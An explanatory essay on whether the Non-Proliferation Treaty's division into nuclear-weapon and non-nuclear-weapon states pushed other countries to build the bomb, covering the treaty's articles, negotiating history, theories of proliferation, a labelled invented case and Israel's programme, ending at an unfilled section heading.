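# Did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states drive others to build the bomb?

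## What does the treaty allow each class of states, and what exactly is being claimed?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, and nearly every state has since joined. The treaty divides its members into two classes: five nuclear-weapon states, which keep the weapons they have, and all other members, which promise never to acquire any. Governments complained about this inequality while diplomats were still drafting the text. Some critics also claim that the treaty drove other states to build the bomb by reserving it for five. Four more states (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) now have nuclear weapons, and whether the unequal rules contributed to this is a historical question. The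 answer also bears on the newer idea of an international regime that would license only a few states or firms to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

### The two classes and their duties

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The definition does not depend on the size of a state's arsenal, its conduct or whether it has joined the treaty, so France and China met it even though they stayed out until 1992. A state that first tested later cannot meet the definition, so it can join only by giving up its weapons.

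Anadolu Agency's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* notes that critics have called the cut-off arbitrary. The exact day probably was, but the contentious choice was to close the list at all. India was the next state to test after China, in May 1974, so any date between their first tests would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states.

Articles I to III set out the duties of each class. A nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. A non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. It must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards cover all the nuclear material in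 the state's peaceful activities, wherever those take place. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, and no article forbids them to build more or better weapons. No article gives them a right to nuclear weapons either; the treaty just doesn't prohibit them from having any. That distinction probably matters more to lawyers than to a government comparing its own duties with those of the five.

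The treaty otherwise treats all parties alike. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they comply with Articles I and II. It also entitles them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Peaceful use overlaps with weapons work, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can, with further work, enrich it for a bomb.

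Article VI contains the disarmament promise, which binds every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. It requires them all to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. Grammatically, "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, so the article sets no date for disarmament. It requires the parties to negotiate but names neither a first step nor anyone to verify it. In an advisory opinion of July 1996, the International Court of Justice read the obligation more strictly and held that the parties must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

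One measure of whether the five have kept their promise is the size of the world's stockpile. By 2018 it had fallen by about 85 percent from a Cold War peak of some 64,000 weapons, the arms-control analyst Kutchesfahani reported that year in *The NPT at 50*. She gives the treaty part of the credit, but how much it deserves is hard to measure because the decline began only in 1988, eighteen years after the treaty entered into force and as the Cold War was ending. The five have also continued to modernise the weapons they keep, which the treaty does not prohibit.

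Article X allows a party to leave the treaty on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but the article sets no penalty for leaving. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified US documents, American officials warned near the end of the negotiations that a country could legally reach a state of "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly arm itself.

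Changing the line between the two classes is much harder than leaving the treaty. An amendment under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* concludes that this effectively blocks any change without clear consensus. A sixth state could therefore join the privileged class only if all five current members agreed.

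### How the negotiators arrived at the division

The treaty grew out of fear that many more states would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that another 21 countries might develop them within a decade. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament worked mainly on nonproliferation from the end of July 1965 until April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009), but the two superpowers worked out the core of the treaty between themselves.

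The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, follows those private talks through the summer of 1966. In July Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US arms control agency, proposed a sentence by which governments possessing nuclear weapons would undertake not to give them to governments without them. That sentence already divides states into two classes, and in Timerbaev's account neither side disputed the division. They argued about the North Atlantic alliance, because the Soviet side wanted the ban to also cover transfers to groups of states, which would rule out a jointly owned Western nuclear force.

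Fisher suggested that the treaty run for five or ten years, with a conference to decide whether it should continue, so that states would not seem to be renouncing the weapon forever. This would have softened the division between the two classes. Washington did not adopt the idea at the time, but Article X of the final text contains a longer version of it, a conference after 25 years to choose between an indefinite extension and a fixed one. The conference met in 1995 and on 11 May made the treaty permanent, so the two-tier structure no longer had a set date for reconsideration. Kutchesfahani records that non-nuclear-weapon states feared permanent extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever and avoid being held to account over disarmament.

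On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen submitted a joint draft to the Geneva committee, and Washington asked other governments to support it (National Security Archive, *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The non-nuclear states then bargained over the terms. India and Sweden had each wanted non-proliferation tied to other measures, including a freeze on weapons production, and Romania wanted specific disarmament steps. Neither superpower would accept these demands. Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate in good faith instead, and this became Article VI. The American documents that Burr (2018) edited as *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* trace the article to the non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The complaint about inequality is thus part of the treaty's origin, and the superpowers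 adopted Mexico's wording because they needed those states' support.

Mexico also helped to obtain Article V, which promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost and without discrimination. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions for excavation and mining. The promise has come to nothing, because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have all since signed a treaty against nuclear explosions of any kind. In *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, García Robles (1968) told his government that Argentina and Brazil saw value in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would not support it while it kept them from carrying out peaceful nuclear explosions themselves.

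In return for renouncing the bomb, the non-nuclear-weapon states got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, but no timetable. Presumably they also valued their neighbours' renunciation. Throughout the negotiations they had pressed for security guarantees, meaning promises by nuclear-armed states to defend them or at least not to attack them with nuclear weapons, but the treaty included none. Argentina's ambassador called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed". Italy, an American ally, was also unhappy about second-class status, according to History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. The UN General Assembly still approved the text on 12 June 1968.

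### Two ways of being excluded

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 states parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Other states still dispute whether that withdrawal was legal. Without North Korea there are 190 members, of which 185 are non-nuclear-weapon states. Four UN members have never joined: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011 and is not relevant here. In the spring of 2026, North Korea's UN envoy said it would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever", as Vanguard's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reported. Iran remains a member, although its parliament has withdrawal bills ready, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

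Saying that the treaty "excluded" a state can mean that the rules bar it from the privileged class, which is true of every state but five, Denmark as much as India. It can also mean that the state is outside the treaty, which is true only of the handful just named. Article IX opens membership to all states, and these states chose to stay out or leave, so "non-party" is a clearer word for them.

Being outside the privileged class is different from being outside the treaty. France and China belonged to the privileged class but did not join the treaty until 1992. Iran has been a party since 1970 but belongs to the lower class. India is outside both the privileged class and the treaty. It objected to the treaty's terms and chose not to join. The sentence "the treaty excluded India, and India built the bomb" suggests that India was turned away, and it gets much of its force from conflating the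 two kinds of exclusion. Staying out of the treaty may also be an effect of wanting the weapon, because a government that means to keep the option open has good reason not to sign it away. A claim that the treaty's inequality drove states to build the bomb therefore has to be about exclusion from the privileged class.

### Three versions of the claim

Versions of the charge are older than the treaty. According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), negotiators worried late in the talks that the superpowers' growing arsenals might prompt other nations to go nuclear. South Africa's delegate made a similar argument at the treaty's review conference in the spring of 2026, saying that the five nuclear powers' modernisation programmes and heavier reliance on nuclear weapons risked creating the conditions for proliferation (quoted in EIN Presswire's *International Relations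 and Cooporation participates in 11th Review Conference*, 2026). Both statements concern what the nuclear powers do with their weapons, and a government could object to that while accepting the two classes as a temporary arrangement. In practice, the two complaints tend to be made together, because slow disarmament makes the division look permanent.

Neither statement specifies how much the inequality is supposed to have contributed to states' decisions to build the bomb. At least three answers are possible, and they differ on what would have happened if the rules had been the same for all states.

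The *strong version* is that the inequality led states to start weapons programmes. In this version, at least one government wanted the bomb because the rules reserved it for others (an exclusion motive), and it would not have tried to build one without the two classes.

On the *middle version* of the claim, a programme had other causes, such as a threatening neighbour, but the treaty's inequality hastened it or made the government less willing to give it up. Under equal rules the programme would still have existed, but it might have started later or moved more slowly, or the government might have agreed to trade it away.

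In the *weak version*, the inequality had no influence on the programme. Officials used the discrimination argument, the public claim that the treaty is unjust because it treats states unequally, only to justify a decision they had made for other reasons. Under equal rules, they would have built the same weapons and justified them differently.

The last two versions overlap. A justification that wins over a doubtful cabinet, or helps a government withstand sanctions, has begun to affect the programme, as the middle version claims. Different versions may also fit different countries. Todd Sechser, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000), nearly rejects the strong version, writing that most countries are not about to build nuclear weapons "simply out of frustration at U ...". He still thought that broken promises did harm, by depriving the United States of the help it needed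 with export controls and sanctions. That harm could occur even if the inequality had never led any government to want the bomb.

### The programmes beside 1968

The dates in the table already constrain these versions of the claim. They are the conventional dates and are approximate, because a program's "start" can mean a first reactor, a first design study or an order to build.

| When | What began | The state's position at the time |
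|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Israel starts building its reactor at Dimona | No treaty exists |
| 1964–65 | India permits first studies of a nuclear explosive | Geneva talks on the treaty are about to start |
| **1 July 1968** | **The treaty opens for signature** | |
| **5 March 1970** | **The treaty enters into force** | |
| January 1972 | Pakistan's leader decides to seek the bomb | Non-party |
| 1972 | India approves building the device it tests in May 1974 | Non-party |
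| 1970s | South Africa turns research on explosives into a weapons programme | Non-party (joins in 1991, having dismantled its weapons) |
| About 1980 | North Korea starts building the Yongbyon reactor, its later source of plutonium | Non-party (joins in 1985) |
| Mid-1980s | Iran starts secret work on uranium enrichment | Party since 1970 |

Only Israel's programme clearly began before 1968. India's began before or after that year, depending on whether one counts from the first studies or from the approval of a device. The timing of the other programmes fits all three versions of the claim, since a programme that began after the treaty may have begun because of it or for reasons that would have applied without it.

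## How could unequal rules make a state want the bomb, and how could we tell?

Dates alone cannot show whether the two-tier structure was to blame. Anyone who thinks it was also has to explain how a legal classification could make a government want a weapon that is expensive and alarms its neighbours. It might have done so in at least five ways. Some could support the strong version of the claim, while others support only the middle version, in which the inequality sped up or hardened a programme that had other causes.

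### Five routes from the rules to the bomb

The simplest route is resentment. A government sees that the rules let China keep nuclear weapons but forbid its own, takes this as an insult, and builds the bomb in reply. Theories of status in international politics explain why the insult might matter. Status is a state's rank in the eyes of others, so a government can lose it without losing territory or money. But leaders differ over how high they think their nation naturally stands beside the foreigners they compare it with, as Hymans (2006) argues in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*. Some accept that it stands lower, and they have little reason to feel insulted by the treaty's ranking. A leader who compares the nation with the country next door also may not care much about a ranking that puts both of them in the lower class.

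The treaty may also have raised the bomb's value as a sign of great-power status by giving five states a legal title that no other state can obtain. An ambitious government could want the bomb for that status even if it thought the treaty's rules were fair.

An approaching deadline could have the same effect on a government that doesn't care about rank. If the rules will soon lock a state into the lower class, it has a reason to act early, even if it doesn't currently need the weapon. This is more plausible reasoning than documented history, and the treaty's dates limit it. The cut-off for the privileged class fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so by then no state could qualify by hurrying. A rush could have happened earlier, among governments that saw the treaty coming, or later, if a government expected export controls or a test ban to close off its options. Either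 way, the government must already have wanted the option, so a deadline supports only the middle version.

Technology denial affects a state's means of building a bomb. If suppliers refuse to sell a state reactors or enrichment equipment, it may develop its own, which foreigners cannot switch off. This may lead to hedging, which means acquiring the ability to build a weapon quickly without building one. Hymans argues that denial might backfire because proud leaders value doing things alone, even when cooperation would get them the same result more cheaply. But a state refused by one supplier can also turn to another. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how Washington demanded that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment and reprocessing as a condition of nuclear cooperation, although the treaty does not require it. The Saudis refused and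 considered Chinese and Russian offers.

Finally, people inside a country can use the grievance for their own ends. Scientists who want a bigger budget, or a party that wants to embarrass the government, can argue that signing the treaty means accepting second-class status, whether or not they believe it. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, points out that supporters of a bomb can answer their opponents more easily when the nuclear powers refuse to ban tests or plan to use nuclear weapons first. His examples concern the nuclear powers' conduct, but supporters could use the treaty's two classes in the same way. If the argument changes the outcome of a close decision, that fits the middle version.

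### What else makes states build nuclear weapons

Sagan's article, the usual starting point for explaining proliferation, sets out three models. In the *security model*, states have no authority above them and must protect themselves. A state whose rival gets the bomb must either build its own or find a nuclear-armed ally. Each new arsenal threatens another state, which the former US secretary of state George Shultz summed up as "proliferation begets proliferation". The treaty is useful in this model because it gives neighbours who hold back some confidence that the others are doing the same. The disarmament promise in Article VI hardly matters, since keeping or breaking it does not change how safe a non-nuclear state is. The two classes hardly matter either, because a state decides whether to build the bomb based on the threats it faces, whether or not the rules are equal.

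The *domestic politics model* starts with people who gain from a weapons programme: the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the military, and politicians whose voters or parties like the idea. They want the programme first and then look for a problem to justify it, such as a foreign threat. They could easily use the treaty as a talking point too. However, Sagan admits that no developed theory identifies when such coalitions form and win, so it is easier to fit the model to a past decision than to predict a new one.

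In the *norms model*, leaders decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on what they think a modern, respectable state does. Sagan compares the weapons with flags, Olympic teams and national airlines, which poor countries maintain at a loss because a proper country is supposed to have them. The treaty has its largest role in this model because it can change that expectation. Sagan concedes that the security model explains the most cases, but he objects to the belief that it explains all of them.

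The political scientist Etel Solingen offers a more specific domestic theory, based on how leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would endanger both. Inward-looking leaders, who rely on self-sufficiency, the army and nationalism, have less to lose by building it and can use it to gain an advantage over political competitors. She uses this contrast to explain why nuclear aspirants in East Asia and the Middle East took different paths. In North Korea, according to East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017), the Kims saw the bomb as protection against an uprising at home while they talked about enemies abroad. An inward-looking leader would presumably find the treaty's inequality useful in a nationalist speech whether or not it bothered him.

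In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans looks at individual leaders. In his theory, those who seek the bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally at odds with a particular enemy and naturally that enemy's equal or better. The first belief produces fear and the second pride, and the two emotions together make the bomb feel necessary. Other leaders lack one or both emotions and are unlikely to seek it. Hymans reports that this difference in outlook separated leaders with definite nuclear ambitions from the rest in France, Australia, Argentina and India.

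His most useful prediction is about leaders who are proud but not fearful, whom he calls "sportsmanlike nationalists". He expects them to develop their own nuclear technology and to resist the treaty because it divides the world into haves and have-nots, but not to seek the bomb. He thinks they could probably accept a disarmament measure that applied to everyone. If he is right, leaders who want the bomb and leaders who don't will both argue that the treaty discriminates, so an outsider can learn little about a leader's intentions from that argument. To test the theory, historians need evidence of a leader's outlook from before the nuclear decision. Otherwise they can label anyone who built a bomb an oppositional nationalist without explaining the decision.

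Hymans also doubts that the treaty deserves much credit for restraint. In the mid-1970s, far more states were already able to build the bomb than had built it, yet by his account the treaty and its inspections were only beginning to affect governments' calculations. He concludes that few leaders wanted the bomb. If he is right, the ban probably didn't provoke many of them either.

### Wanting prestige without a treaty

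Prestige and exclusion are easy to confuse because both concern rank. France shows the difference, since it tested its first bomb in 1960, before any treaty excluded it. Sagan quotes a French five-year plan of 1951 whose purpose was "to ensure that in 10 years' time France will still be an important country". Prime Minister Mendès-France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry funded work on a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when Soviet threats and American economic pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt. The usual security explanation is that France learned from this crisis that it could not rely on Washington.

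Sagan points out that West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden also had the technical ability, faced the same Soviet threat and had similar reasons to doubt American promises, but none of them built the bomb. The comparison is rough, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Still, the early dates and the fact that only France among these states built the bomb make prestige a better explanation than Suez.

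An exclusion motive is narrower than a desire for rank, because it should disappear if the rules treated every state alike. But equal rules could mean either that every state may have the bomb or that none may. If every state could have it, a government seeking grandeur might build one anyway, as France did. A ban on all nuclear weapons might satisfy the same government, but only because its rivals would lose their bombs too. Showing an exclusion motive therefore requires evidence that leaders cared about the rank the treaty assigns, not just about rank in general.

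The treaty may even have reduced the prestige of building a bomb. Sagan argues that a nuclear test brought a state into an admired club in the 1960s, but that by the 1990s respectability came from belonging to the treaty. His example is Ukraine, which became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and voted in November 1994 to join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Many Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons was the best way to raise the country's standing, because the newest candidates for the nuclear club were North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Sagan suggests that without the treaty, keeping the arsenal would have put Ukraine in the company of France and China instead.

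Ukraine is a favourable case for this argument. It was a new state that wanted recognition and was under heavy economic pressure. Hymans also notes that it never had operational control of the weapons. A government that already considers its country a great power might see the same treaty as an obstacle to the rank it believes the country deserves.

### Farago's defence of the security model

Farago re-examines several of Sagan's cases and adds Iran and North Korea. He accepts that norms and domestic politics affect nuclear decisions but argues that security concerns lie behind both. Sagan had attributed Argentina's restraint to new, economically liberal governments. Farago replies that defeat by Britain in the Falklands War of 1982 helped bring down the military regime, and that this change eased Argentina's relations with other countries. He points out that Ukraine insisted on security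 assurances in an international document before it disarmed. He also argues that war with Iraq overcame religious objections to the bomb in Iran, and that economic desperation led North Korea to accept a nuclear freeze in 1994 against its army's wishes.

The point about Ukraine is good, because a government that cared only about respectability would not have needed the assurances. Elsewhere Farago's "security" becomes very broad. For North Korea it includes avoiding economic collapse so that the Kim regime survives, which is close to Solingen's theory. He also suggests that South Africa's last white government was meeting a security need when it destroyed its bombs to keep them from the African National Congress, its domestic opponent. If a government's fear of its own citizens counts as security, few nuclear decisions could contradict the model. The model explains less but can be tested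 when "security" means military threats from other states.

Neither Sagan nor Farago names a state that built the bomb because the treaty reserved it for others. This is only modest evidence against the strong version of the claim, because neither was looking for such a state.

### Why official speeches prove little

Most evidence for the exclusion motive consists of speeches, and leaders have an interest in presenting their choices as good for the nation. Sagan's account of South Africa shows how misleading such speeches can be. In March 1993 President de Klerk told parliament that the country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops built up in Angola from 1975. But preliminary research on nuclear devices had begun in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines. Engineers secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and Prime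 Minister Vorster approved the construction of explosive devices later that year, before the Cubans intervened in October 1975. The threat de Klerk described may explain why the programme later became military, as Farago argues, but it cannot explain how the programme began.

Complaining about discrimination also has no downside for a government, appeals to the many others in the lower class and puts the five nuclear-weapon states on the defensive. A government with a secret programme would rather talk about injustice than admit that it fears its neighbour or wants to dominate it. But governments with no programme can make the same complaint sincerely, so the complaint alone does not show whether a government is seeking the bomb.

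Speeches have some value as evidence. A statement carries more weight if it predates the decision, damages the speaker's case or matches what the speaker said in private. Private papers have faults too, since ministers may write with later readers in mind and governments choose what to release. Some papers no longer exist. Before de Klerk announced the South African programme, his government burned the programme's plans and the history of its decisions.

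### Five tests

The explanations above lead to different expectations about what a government did and what its members said among themselves. The table turns those expectations into five questions to ask about each country.

| Test | Supports an exclusion motive | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing:** did the programme begin before the treaty? | Work starts or speeds up once the state learns the treaty's terms | Leaders had already committed themselves to a weapon |
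| **Private records:** do they mention the inequality? | Decision-makers give it to each other as a reason | They ignore it, or discuss it only as something to say in public |
| **Guarantee:** did the state accept or seek a security guarantee instead? | It refuses a credible guarantee because it would remain in the lower class | It accepts one and stops, or builds only after failing to get one |
| **Price:** did the state trade its objection away? | It refuses every offer that leaves the two classes in place | It drops the objection in return for money, technology or protection |
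| **Like states:** did equally excluded states behave alike? | Most capable states in the lower class build weapons | Most do not, and the builders have something else in common |

The timing test counts most against the strong version, because a treaty cannot cause a decision made before anyone expected the treaty. It is less decisive against the middle version, because a programme can start for one reason and speed up for another, and governments could anticipate the treaty from the mid-1960s.

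The guarantee test comes from the security model. Sagan reasons that a state which fears a nuclear rival should either rush to build a bomb or make a serious effort to get a nuclear ally's protection. A guarantee removes the threat but leaves the state in the treaty's lower class, so the state's choice helps to distinguish fear from resentment. The result can still mislead, because a government may refuse a guarantee when it doubts the promise, as de Gaulle did when he asked Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk their own cities for Paris. A government may also accept a guarantee and continue its own work in secret, as Hymans expects of leaders who feel both fear and pride.

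A state that drops its objection in return for something may still have been sincere, since people accept compensation for real injuries. What it accepts is better evidence of its motives. Sagan proposed giving Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. A government that would give up the bomb for such a seat evidently cares about rank, while one that settles for power stations probably had other concerns.

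Nearly all the treaty's members are in the class barred from having nuclear weapons, so being in that class cannot by itself explain why a few states built them. Inequality might still matter in combination with something rarer, such as a proud leader or a hostile neighbour. A fair test would therefore compare states that had the industry and engineers to build a bomb but differed in these other respects. Statistics and surveys can extend this comparison to many more countries and people than case histories can.

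### An invented case

Suppose a country called Marenia has a research reactor, good engineers and a border dispute with a larger neighbour, Velland. In 1963 Marenia's army asks three physicists to study building a bomb. In 1969 its foreign minister tells the United Nations that the treaty is an insult to every nation in its lower class, and Marenia refuses to sign. In 1973, four months after Velland moves troops to the border, Marenia's cabinet approves building a weapon. Marenia dismantles its two bombs in 1988 and joins the treaty.

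The study predates the treaty negotiations, so the treaty did not create Marenia's interest in the bomb. The approval came nearly five years after the treaty opened for signature and only four months after the border crisis. That timing fits fear of Velland better, although the crisis could have been an excuse for a decision the army already wanted.

The 1973 cabinet minutes run to sixty pages, nearly all about Velland's army. One minister says signing the treaty would make Marenia a second-rate country for good. The prime minister answers that this is a useful line for the United Nations. The minister's remark is evidence of an exclusion motive, and the prime minister's reply is evidence of the weak version, in which the inequality serves only as a justification.

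Marenia had also asked Washington for a defence treaty in 1970 and 1972, and Washington declined both times. These requests weigh heavily against the strong version, because they show that the government was willing to stay in the lower class, without a bomb of its own, in return for an American guarantee. In 1988 Marenia got a defence agreement and loans for two power reactors, and it stopped objecting to the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though the treaty had not changed.

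Four other countries had similar industries and also called the treaty unjust, but none built a bomb. Three had no dangerous neighbour, and the fourth had one but was allied with the United States. Five countries are too few to prove much, but Marenia differed from the other four in its lack of protection, not in its legal status.

On this evidence the strong version fails for Marenia, and the middle version depends on the minister who spoke of a second-rate country. If the cabinet approved the weapon by six votes to five and he was in the majority, the inequality may have decided the outcome even though his colleagues cared only about Velland. A new document could also change the verdict, such as a letter showing that Washington had in fact offered the defence treaty in 1972 and that the prime minister had turned it down because Marenia would still be "one of the forbidden". Exclusion would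 then be the best explanation for the bomb, and we would have to explain the cabinet's long discussion of Velland's army some other way.

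## Could the treaty have caused Israel's programme, which began before it?

Israel began working towards a bomb about a decade before the treaty opened for signature, so the strong version of the claim cannot be true of Israel. The middle version needs a closer look, because Israel built its first devices while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, and it did not finally refuse to sign until 1970.

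### Ben-Gurion's project

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, launched the programme in the mid- to late 1950s, when only three countries had nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen and William Burr of the National Security Archive have spent years getting documents on the programme released. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (2025), they describe the bomb as a "never again" pledge by leaders who remembered the Holocaust and wanted to secure the country's future.

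In 1957 France secretly agreed to help build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. The plans included a reactor and an even more secret six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. A reactor alone might have been for research, but the separation plant would give Israel material for weapons. The plant's inclusion in the original plans is good evidence that Ben-Gurion wanted at least the option of a bomb from the start.

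American officials discovered the Dimona site in 1960. That December, one intelligence committee reported that it would include a separation plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes this as the only known American report of the period to say so outright. Later estimates treated the question as open. Ben-Gurion told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science, and he told the American ambassador that Israel was "not a satellite of America". The remark shows pride wounded by American supervision. No treaty yet ranked Israel below other states, and the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out that Israel had broken no international law or agreement by building Dimona.

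### The guarantee Kennedy would not give

In April 1963 President Kennedy demanded that American scientists inspect Dimona twice a year. Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just proclaimed a military union for "the liberation of Palestine", and Ben-Gurion, instead of addressing the demand, warned Kennedy of "another Holocaust" and asked for security guarantees. Kennedy refused because he thought openly favouring Israel would damage American relations with the Arab states.

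On the guarantee test, the evidence that Israel built a bomb out of fear after failing to get protection is weaker than it looks. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the letters, treats Ben-Gurion's request partly as a way of avoiding inspections and doubts that he necessarily saw the Arab proclamation as a mortal threat. Kennedy had also told Foreign Minister Golda Meir a few months earlier that the United States would support Israel if anyone invaded it. Nobody can say whether a formal guarantee would have stopped work at Dimona. But whether he was sincere or stalling, Ben-Gurion appealed to Kennedy on the grounds of Israel's survival, not its rank.

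Ben-Gurion resigned in June 1963. Kennedy then warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol took more than six weeks to agree, in principle, to regular visits. American teams, which had visited in 1961 and 1962, came once a year from 1964 to 1969.

Before each visit the Israelis spent weeks disguising parts of the site. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel had finished the separation plant by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the plant was complete or nearly so, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The inspectors who went to Dimona that April still reported that no such plant existed or was being built.

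### A device by June 1967

*Israel's Secret Plan to Nuke the Egyptian Desert* (Cohen, 2017) reports that Israel assembled two or three crude nuclear devices in May 1967, as war with Egypt approached. Some officials drew up a plan to explode one in the Sinai desert as a warning if the country faced destruction. Israel won the war in six days and never used the plan.

Much of this account comes from one witness, Yitzhak Ya'akov, who was the army's senior liaison with the nuclear project and drafted the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *Yitzhak "Ya’tza" Ya’akov*. He spoke to Cohen in 1999 and 2000, and Cohen published the interviews in 2017, after Ya'akov's death. Michael Oren, an Israeli minister who had written a history of the war, rejected the report of the plan, according to The Forward's *Did Israel Have Nuclear ‘Doomsday’ Plan In Six-Day War?* A sceptic who relied on American documents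 instead would date the first weapon to after the treaty opened for signature, because the State Department concluded only in September 1969 that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Israel would still have built the reactor and the separation plant before the treaty opened.

The dates also suggest that Israel was not rushing to beat the treaty's cut-off of 1 January 1967. It had some plutonium in 1966 but, on Cohen's account, assembled no device until a military crisis in May 1967. Even the explosion planned for the Sinai would have come five months after the cut-off.

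### What the treaty changed

The treaty gave American officials a new request to make of Israel, that it sign. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence who was negotiating the sale of Phantom jets to Israel, tried and failed to link the sale to Israel's signature. He also tried to clarify Israel's promise, repeated since 1965, that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Warnke thought a state introduced the weapon once it possessed all the parts, while Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, thought it took a test or a public announcement. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing, and each government kept its own definition.

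The argument continued under President Nixon. Papers published by Burr and Cohen (2014) show that the State and Defense Departments agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop its weapons work, but State wanted to begin with persuasion while Defense wanted to be tough from the start. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that failing to press Israel would involve the United States "in a conspiracy with Israel". One Pentagon official proposed a trade in which Israel would stop the work and eventually sign, and Washington would promise steady military aid. The offer would have tested Israel's terms for stopping, but Nixon refused to use the Phantoms as leverage, so it is impossible to know what Israel would have accepted.

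In July 1969 American officials asked Rabin what the promise about "introducing" weapons meant, whether Israel would sign the treaty and what it intended to do with its missiles. He put off answering and later explained that the subject was difficult so close to an election. Nixon and Meir, by then prime minister, discussed the matter alone on 26 September. Neither country's archives seem to record what they agreed. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a weapon, and that Nixon in return stopped pressing her. Historians call this the Nixon–Meir understanding. On 23 February 1970, ten days before the treaty entered into force, Rabin told Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that in light of that conversation Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". The White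 House then ended the visits to Dimona.

The understanding rests on opacity, Israel's practice of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Opacity let both governments avoid a public clash with the treaty. Kissinger wrote in July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He told Nixon that the new formula would let Washington say it had Israel's assurance that it would remain "a non-nuclear state as defined in the NPT". Read literally, this assured almost nothing, because the treaty counts a state as non-nuclear if it had exploded no device by the cut-off date, even if it has weapons in storage. A test would have been much harder to explain away, because Washington would have had to punish a friend or excuse it while waiting for other governments to ratify the treaty.

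The treaty therefore probably affected how Israel kept its bomb more than whether it kept one. Even that effect is easy to overstate, since Israel had hidden the project from the beginning. Nothing in the American papers suggests that the treaty's inequality sped up the work or hardened Israel's refusal, but those papers record only what Israelis chose to tell Americans.

### Israel's reasons for staying out

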